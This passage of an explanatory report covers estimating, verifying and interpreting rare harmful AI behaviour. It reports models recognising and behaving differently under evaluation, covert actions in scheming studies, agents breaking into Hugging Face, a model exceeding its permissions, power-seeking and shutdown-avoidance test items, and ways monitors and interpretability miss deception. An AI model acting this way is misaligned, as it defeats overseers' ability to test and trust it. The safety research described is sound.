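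Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms are rarer than this for Olmo's answers, but the judge may not be equally accurate for every model.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

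Elicitation probabilities also allow developers to make forecasts about queries they have not tried. Jones and colleagues wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of queries from a test on a few hundred. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises as p rises, and has no upper or lower limit.
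3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, note the fraction of all the test queries that score at least as high, and take the logarithm of that fraction.
4. Fit a straight line, log(fraction) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line. The score that only one query in n should reach is −(log n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns this score back into a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which looks like a slip.)

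Suppose a developer finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. These probabilities have scores of −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
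| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown no failures. But according to the forecast, the worst query in a million might produce a failure about once in 15 attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample approaches one of three standard shapes. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, becomes a straight line when plotted as in step 4. Jones and colleagues explain why they would expect elicitation probabilities to have this shape, but they argue by analogy with how models improve during training and do not prove it. The main evidence for the line is that it often fitted their data.

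### How accurate the forecasts were

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues studied requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with results for samples of up to 90,000 queries. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

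Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, that share rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

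The size of the errors depended on what the researchers were forecasting. They measured their average errors in powers of ten, and the table shows these as factors.

| What they forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of a harmful sentence | Factor of 50 | Factor of 230 |
| Share of queries that exceed a set probability of producing a harmful keyword | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
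| Chance that at least one of all the answers contains the harmful sentence | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

If the factor of 50 and the 72% of forecasts that fell within a factor of ten describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer would not know in advance which forecasts would be that far off.

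The last row comes from a different experiment. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved the model gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt and forecast how often a prompt would make the model prefer that option. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

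In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. Their predictions of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. The error was small partly because 100 to 500 answers per query were too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 500, and this narrower range of possible values limited how large an error could be.

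A forecast also depends heavily on a few measurements. In the worked example, if the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the 1-in-a-million query would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%. If it had a probability of 0.03%, the forecast would rise to 19%. In a test of 1,000 queries, that measurement comes from a single query, which another sample might not have included.

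Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They believe their method would also work for deployments too large to check, because they would only need to extend the line slightly. But the line is useful only if the next failures follow the same pattern as the most extreme results in the test. For example, in the emergent misalignment experiments, test queries without the trigger phrase would have revealed little about the hostile answers that the phrase produced.

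### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Direct sampling is an inefficient way to measure a very small elicitation probability. To measure a probability p to within about 10%, testers need to observe around 100 failures, which takes around 100/p samples. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, this means around ten million samples for one query.

Importance sampling reduces the number. Testers sample from a substitute model that fails more often, and then give each failure a weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability that the target model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the substitute gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k samples is:

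estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all k answers

If the target model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the substitute gives it half the time, about 500 of 1,000 samples from the substitute will be harmful. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the target's actual rate. With 1,000 samples from the target itself, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

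Angell and colleagues built their substitutes by modifying the target model's activations and blending the result with the original, then chose the version that should give the most stable estimates. In tests of harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders could not use it on most commercial models.

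The researchers also asked a language model to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. These were meant to be innocuous paraphrases that different users might type, but they often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28% for the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate of the risk for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for another.

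Angell and colleagues then tried to forecast the risk of queries they had set aside. If a fraction F of queries have an elicitation probability below some danger level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F at 99.9%, 1,000 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. They estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, and their forecasts matched the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and because they had only about twice as many queries to forecast as to learn from.

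### When the substitute fails in the wrong way

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a particular estimate can be far off. Suppose a target model has two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The substitute model sampled in its place gives A half the time and B only once in a million. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain A and not B, so the estimate will be about half the true risk. If B does appear once, its weight is 50, and the estimate jumps to about 5%, which is 500 times too high.

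Reichherzer and colleagues observed both kinds of error. They studied a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that had been further trained to write secure code. In one programming task, the model failed about 12 times in 100,000. None of these faulty programs appeared among the failures of the more error-prone substitute. Importance sampling estimated the failure rate at 1.3% of its true value, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2%. The interval was narrow because it could not account for kinds of failure missing from the sample, and this made the estimate look precise.

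Their own method, ALE, uses two versions of a model, either from before and after safety training or from an earlier and a later stage of it. It calculates how the training changed the probability of each token, and reverses that change until failures become common. It then measures the failure rate at that point and how quickly the rate is changing, and extrapolates back to the safer model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts, and the worst was about eight times too low. The evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code, and the method works only if the training changed the failure rate in a fairly regular way.

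Someone also has to know how to make the substitute fail. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) object that Angell's method needs examples of the failure to start with, and these may be too rare to find. They instead adjust the weights of a copy of the model, guided by a signal that shows whether it is getting closer to the failure. They report estimates for events as rare as one in a billion. For the events they could check most reliably, with probabilities below one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. The estimates were still imprecise. For a small model, 95% of repeated runs gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. The events were also simple, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and had true rates that the researchers could verify.

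### Unusual inputs instead of unlucky answers

In the work on substitute models, the query stays the same and the answer varies randomly. A model can also be completely predictable but fail on a very small share of inputs, like the Therac-25, which skipped its check on every 256th pass.

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it low-probability estimation. Researchers had already studied a version of it for image networks. Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two or four layers, which always chose the most probable token. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code, and asked how often the model would choose a particular token. The true rates, which they established by running 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.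 They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

They compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling over inputs, searched for inputs that produce the token and then corrected for the bias introduced by the search. The second recorded the network's activations on ordinary inputs, split each set of activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many of the artificial cases would produce the token, so it did not need to find a real input that did.

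Searching for inputs gave better results overall, but Wu and Hilton explain why it could fail in the cases that matter most. Their example is a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular code, but easy to estimate how often that code will occur, because the codes behave like random numbers. A search could fail in the same way to find a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model.

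Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that input searches often failed for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, which someone could easily mistake for evidence of safety. An estimate of zero also breaks Wu and Hilton's way of scoring the methods, which divides the true probability by the estimate. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates to avoid this, but they calculated the adjustment from the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

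Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that works for zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their new method usually scored better. When underestimates counted much more, the older method of recombining activations scored better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is usually less accurate when both errors count about equally.

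One new method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, which is common enough to measure. *SCARCE*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to a population of users in which a small share are trying to make a model break its rules. They calculate that working in stages would take about 100,000 samples for such an event, compared with ten million for direct sampling. Their estimates for language models differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were themselves uncertain by about 28%.

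Researchers have tried most of these methods on small models or simple events because they need to know the right answer to check an estimate. For example, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. These experiments show that the mathematics can work, but they provide little direct evidence about how often a large agent would attack a company.

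### What a good estimate still leaves out

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires deciding what to count. Before anyone had reported emergent misalignment, a developer could have measured precisely how often a model wrote insecure code and still not learned that the model would also recommend enslaving humans. A broad category such as "harmful" helps, but the judge must then detect kinds of harm that its designers may not have considered.

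The judge also has to be more reliable than the model. If a model does something harmful once in a million answers, and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful answer. People can review the flagged answers, but they will not see the harmful ones the judge missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that escape detection.

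A forecast of a model's behaviour over a million queries assumes that they come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the source differs. People who want to misuse a model will change their requests when one fails, and ordinary users will find new uses for it. Developers can reduce the problem by sampling from records of real use, although these only cover what people have asked so far.

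### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell evaluations from real use. A model can behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive, because test questions often have a recognisable style and training may have taught the model to respond differently to it.

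Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The researchers had told the models to look for tests, so the result doesn't show how often models recognise tests unprompted.

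Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked, unprompted, that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. The share in which it recognised a test could be higher, because it may not always have mentioned it.

Recognising a test also seems to change how models behave. The study with 2,800 clean runs, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), trained OpenAI models not to hide things from their users. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. The training therefore probably reduced covert behaviour by less than the measured drop, though nobody knows how much less.

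These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A model may behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, even when it recognises the test, so test results can overstate risk as well as understate it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were in an evaluation, and break-ins became much rarer when OpenAI made the conditions more like ordinary use.

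Better statistics on test queries cannot predict how a model will behave in use if it behaves differently when a query looks real. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something harmful when a query looks like a test, and a one-in-100 chance when it looks real. Importance sampling on the test queries could correctly estimate the one-in-a-billion figure, but that figure would be useless for predicting what happens after release. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the risk over a range of inputs wide enough to include any input the model might receive in use, even if each realistic input is very rare in that range. This would need an estimator that works without finding the dangerous inputs, and a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

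### A problem that tests did find

Tests are much better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI could decide against releasing it without knowing why this happened.

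If a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that it will do so at least once in 300 independent runs. The word "reliably" suggests that the failures were common enough to appear in ordinary testing, although the report doesn't include a rate. OpenAI also had to act on what it found, which it failed to do in time before the attack on Hugging Face.

Confirming a fix would be harder than finding the fault. Suppose OpenAI retrained the model so that it exceeded its permissions in no more than one run in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence through direct testing, OpenAI would need about 300,000 runs without a violation, and the model would have to behave the same way in those runs as it would after release.

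## Can it be proved that behaviour stays within bounds?

Even 300,000 test runs without a failure cannot show what a model will do on the next one. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those that nobody thought to try. The hand-written 10 kW cap on the heating controller is a simple example. If the calculated power is above 10 kW, the program outputs 10. Otherwise it outputs the calculated power, which is 10 or less. These two cases cover every temperature, so no tests are needed to show that the output stays within the cap.

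Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. Software usually finds the proof or checks each step. But people still have to supply the specification, and the proof depends on assumptions about whatever it leaves out.

### Proofs about hand-written code

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use the processor and memory. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified seL4, explains in *The Proof* that the kernel's machine code does what a formal specification describes and nothing more. The specification in turn satisfies standard security properties such as integrity, which limits what data each program can change. In 2009 the researchers had proved only that the C source code matched the specification. According to the seL4 website, they later extended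 the proof to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that translates C into machine code.

Proving this took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code it covered. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years.

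The seL4 kernel's developers reported in 2009 that early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and that verification then revealed another 144. According to the seL4 website, the proof also rules out whole classes of error, including arithmetic exceptions, the kind of error that shut down Ariane 5's guidance units. A similar proof for Ariane's software would have failed at the unprotected conversion unless the engineers had stated a limit on horizontal speed. Someone could then have compared that limit with the new rocket's trajectory.

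seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. The hardware must work as described, the assembly code must be correct, and the processor's caches, which hold recently used data, must not affect what the kernel does. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secret data through timing effects in those caches. A proof that leaves out timing cannot rule out such attacks.

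CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. By a common estimate, the compiler and its proof took about six person-years and 100,000 lines. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs and found faults in every one, more than 325 in all. CompCert's faults were outside the verified part. Some were in the unverified code that first reads the program, and others arose because the formal description of a processor omitted the limit on a 16-bit number. After CompCert's developers fixed the faults, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more cases of it producing wrong code.

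This is good evidence that verification works in practice, since independent testers tried hard to find faults in the verified part and failed.

### How to bound a network's output

The people who verified the seL4 kernel knew what each part of it was for, which nobody knows about a large network. But the network is still a fixed formula, so a program called a verifier can calculate limits on the network's output without anyone knowing what the weights mean.

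A network with two neurons shows how. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the network computes:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The same is true of the second neuron, so the method bounds their sum, y, between 0 and 1. But y is the distance between x and 0.5, which is never more than 0.5. The range is too wide because the method allows both neurons to output 0.5 at once, when at least one of them is always zero.

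Splitting the range at 0.5 solves this. When x is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron outputs zero and the second outputs between 0 and 0.5. When x is between 0.5 and 1, the first outputs between 0 and 0.5 and the second outputs zero. The total is between 0 and 0.5 in both halves, which is the exact answer.

If the specification required y to stay below 0.6, the simple method could not confirm this, even though it is true. Such a method is sound, because it never approves a false claim, but incomplete, because it fails to confirm some true ones. A complete method settles every question, given enough time.

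Each split fixes one neuron as on or off, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations. Verifiers can usually rule out huge numbers of these together, but no known method does so quickly for every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard and that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

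*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 small networks that illustrate what NP-hard means. Each network encodes a logic puzzle and can produce a certain output only if that puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades without success.

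Verifiers can avoid many splits by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.25. In the example, the first neuron's output is therefore at most 0.5x, and the second's is at most 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives 0.5, the exact limit, without any splitting. In a larger network, the lines usually fit less well and the errors build up from layer to layer, so the verifier has to start splitting again.

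### From collision avoidance to photographs

Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, an influential verifier, in 2017. It put off deciding whether each neuron was on or off, and split the problem into separate cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn. They checked, for example, whether a network would ever advise that there was no conflict when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

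The networks have only 300 neurons each, but the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 cases within 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in the other 47. Developers can run the network on a counterexample to see the failure.

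The table compares this with other results from the competition. Unless it says otherwise, the results are those of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions over every allowed state, described by two to six numbers | 6 proved and 6 disproved, out of 12 |
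| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | Stated changes to the pixels of one photograph do not change the answer | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Image recognition (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the answer | 123 proved, out of 200; another verifier claimed all 200 |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties proved for it were much narrower. Each covered variations of a single photograph, and in the easiest cases only one pixel could change. Some of the proofs cover more pictures than anyone could ever test, but all of those pictures are close to existing photographs, so the proofs do not rule out a bizarre answer to a new kind of picture. The collision-avoidance and control proofs are more useful for unfamiliar conditions because they cover large ranges of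 inputs, or even every possible input. This is feasible partly because each input consists of only a few numbers.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. The vision transformers are tiny, and their designers had made them shallower and narrower to make verification easier, but the winning verifier still ran out of time on 77 of the 200 cases.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for two versions of an image network. The first was trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. It identified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of test pictures a verifier could also prove that such changes would not alter the correct answer. The second was trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, and the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

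Verifiers can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed verifier, and one from the winner, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. One verifier's reported success on all 200 vision-transformer cases is hard to assess, because it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and the benchmark's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, which would have helped to expose mistakes. Many verifiers' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results.

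The AI coding tool Claude Code took two months to write Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the competition. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main part of the competition, but users would still have to trust code that perhaps nobody has read in full. In the long term, the organisers want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. People would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

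### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verifiers of this kind use the weights without interpreting them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using an explanation of how the network works. They studied small transformers with a single attention layer that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

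If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is. But the networks mostly worked by giving the largest number the most attention and copying it to the output, which suggests a shorter proof. It has to establish how much more attention the larger number gets in each of about 2,000 pairs, and show that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

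Some made-up figures show how these facts combine. Suppose that copying a number with all the network's attention would put it 10 points ahead of any other number. If the largest number gets at least 90% of the attention, it gains a lead of at least 9 points. In the worst case, the other numbers reduce this by 1 point, leaving the right answer 8 points ahead. No one has to run the network on any particular list to show this. But if the two largest numbers are 37 and 36, the network may divide its attention almost equally between them. Whoever writes the proof must then either count such lists as possible errors, which weakens the guarantee, or check them separately, which makes the proof longer.

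*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can judge an explanation of a network by using it to prove a guarantee about the network's behaviour. A more faithful explanation gives a stronger guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The test is demanding because a plausible explanation that leaves out much of the network's computation will produce a guarantee too weak to be useful.

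The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, which are small leftovers in the computation that fit no explanation. Suppose there are 100, each able to change a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel out and change the score by about 1 point. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the wrong way, which would change the score by 10 points and eliminate the lead in the example. The problem compounds with more layers. Arguments about typical cases could replace worst-case proofs, but they would give less assurance about rare behaviour.

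Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work. Wu's team applied it to small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Even if the method worked for much larger models, it would not directly settle questions about extreme behaviour because, like the PAC bounds described earlier, it bounds only how often a model is wrong, not how bad its errors could be.

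### Bounds for language models

Most attempts to certify language models combine proof with sampling. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports one such attempt on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the model's next-token prediction stays the same under small shifts in the numbers that represent the text. For one size of shift, it certified 40% of 50 samples. The calculation includes a safety margin that the researchers chose by sampling. A smaller margin gave a rate of 54%, but some of the certificates were wrong. With the larger margin, sampling found no wrong certificates for 150 texts, some of which the researchers had used with a smaller model. This is not a proof in the strict sense, because up to 2% of certificates could still be wrong by the rule of three, and sampling might have missed some errors.

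*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. In the textbook's example, the branch "all of" had a probability of about 0.9%. If that continuation were harmful, finding it would prove that the probability of harm was at least 0.9%, and finding more harmful branches could only raise this minimum.

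The tree is far too large to search completely, so the researchers use the model's activations to guess which branches are likely to be harmful. Poor guesses affect only how many harmful branches the search finds. Each harmful branch found adds its exact probability to the total, so the total is a sound lower bound, meaning the true probability cannot be below it.

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues also provide upper bounds, but these come from ordinary sampling and hold only with 95% confidence. In four experiments on requests about dangerous or illegal activities, the sound lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million, while the upper bounds ranged from 4% to 28%. Even in the best case, the upper bound was about 75,000 times the lower one. The upper bounds were high largely because the researchers allowed only 1,000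 tokens per test, which, judging by the figures, was enough for between 11 and 95 answers. More samples would lower the upper bounds, but slowly: under the rule of three, halving a bound takes about twice as many samples.

In principle, the tree could also provide a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. If the search had found harmless answers with a combined probability of 99%, the probability of harm could be at most 1%. But proving that harm was rarer than one in a million would mean finding harmless answers that account for more than 99.9999% of the total probability. That could take an enormous number of answers, because an answer of 128 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about one in 700,000.

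The sound part of this method can therefore prove that a model can give a harmful answer, but not that such answers are rare. It also covers only one wording of one request, and Angell's team found that rewording a request could change the risk enormously.

### Deciding what to prove

In three of the four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. This test would count a refusal that mentioned one of the terms as harmful and miss dangerous advice that used none of them. Their method can use a better judge, such as another language model, but a proof would then show only how often that judge would classify answers as harmful, and the judge may be as opaque as the model it judges.

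Even a specification that seems clear can allow harmful behaviour. The quadratic controller described earlier satisfies the specification "The heating must stay between 0 and 10 kW" at every temperature from −40°C to 20°C. A verifier would correctly approve the controller, even though it turns the heating off at −40°C.

The owner could add a rule that the heating must never fall as the weather gets colder. The quadratic would fail this test, but a controller that never turned on would pass both. Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean." The owner wants the rooms to stay warm, and proving that would require a description of how the building loses heat and what happens when people open the windows. The proof would then depend on that description.

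Specifications are even harder to write for language. One test in the 2026 competition uses two small networks that classify sentences, including questions to medical chatbots. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a point defined by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those points. Verifiers had to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. But a box can contain points that match no real sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, so a proof may not cover what a user types.

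The property "never does serious harm" has no agreed formal statement. People disagree about what counts as harm, and the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Whether an answer causes harm also depends on events that the model cannot observe.

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" accept much of this but think it is manageable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that the specification need not capture all human values, since a system with a narrow task may need only a few precise limits. The world model can include uncertainty, in which case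 the guarantee is a limit on the probability of harm. AI systems could help write the models and proofs, which people would then check.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world complete enough to support strong guarantees about most of the threats people worry about. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, someone would need a reliable model of the human body. Allowing for uncertainty helps only if the model includes the right possibilities. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 gave precise probabilities but left out programming errors.

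A capable AI could make such omissions more dangerous. If it searches for the most effective plan that the specification allows, it may find one that works only because the world model leaves something out, much as Wang's adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged. Writing proofs faster would not solve this, because a proof could be correct even when the world model it relies on is incomplete.

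The supporters' case is strongest when the environment that the proof must model is a well-defined machine. For example, a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory needs a model of a processor, which engineers have already written. A proof about a general-purpose assistant that gives medical advice would need a model of its users and of what they do with the advice.

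## Can looking inside a model show that it will do nothing extreme?

A verifier treats a network's weights as numbers in a formula. Interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers do, partly in the hope of finding dangerous behaviour before it appears in testing or use.

Showing that a model contains a harmful mechanism requires understanding much less of the model than showing that it contains none. In work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI's researchers found a direction in a model's activations that led to more harmful answers when they strengthened it. They could show that this mechanism was present while understanding only a tiny part of the network. To show that the network had no other mechanism for harmful answers, they would have had to account for everything in it that could affect an answer.

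### Why absence is harder to show than presence

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Neel Nanda gave an example of how something can seem to be gone from a model when it isn't. Researchers had altered a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When it then gave directions to the tower, it said to take a train to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. Nanda thinks the edit drowned out the old fact without removing it. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model answered "Rome".

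He has the same complaint about attempts to make models forget dangerous information. These often suppress the information without removing it, and undoing the suppression is much easier than teaching the model the information again.

Even if researchers understand 98% of a network's parts, the other 2% could cause all of the risk of extreme behaviour.

The usual ways of scoring an explanation would not reveal that it had left out a rare but dangerous part of a network. For example, part of a network might do nothing except in one case in a million, when it raises the score of a dangerous answer by 10 points. If the rest of the network gives this score a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, the rare part adds only about 10² × 0.000001 = 0.0001 to the variance. An explanation could therefore account for 99.99% of the variation in the score and still leave out the dangerous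 part.

Labelling every part might not be enough either. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, the neurons for pointed objects and socks might contribute to a dangerous plan only when they fire together. More realistically, he worries that a model might have no single concept that means "I'm lying to you right now", and that deception might instead emerge from many simple rules of thumb. For example, a model might have one rule that favours answers users like, another that leaves out problems nobody asked about, and another that reports a task as finished once most of it is done. Together these rules could hide a failed safety check, even though each could pass an inspection on its own.

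Readers debated a possible way round this in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay Nanda published in May 2025. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. In a further reply, a commenter warned that the labels might not mean quite what researchers think, and that nobody knows what could emerge from combining many things that each make sense alone.

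### What sparse autoencoders find and what they miss

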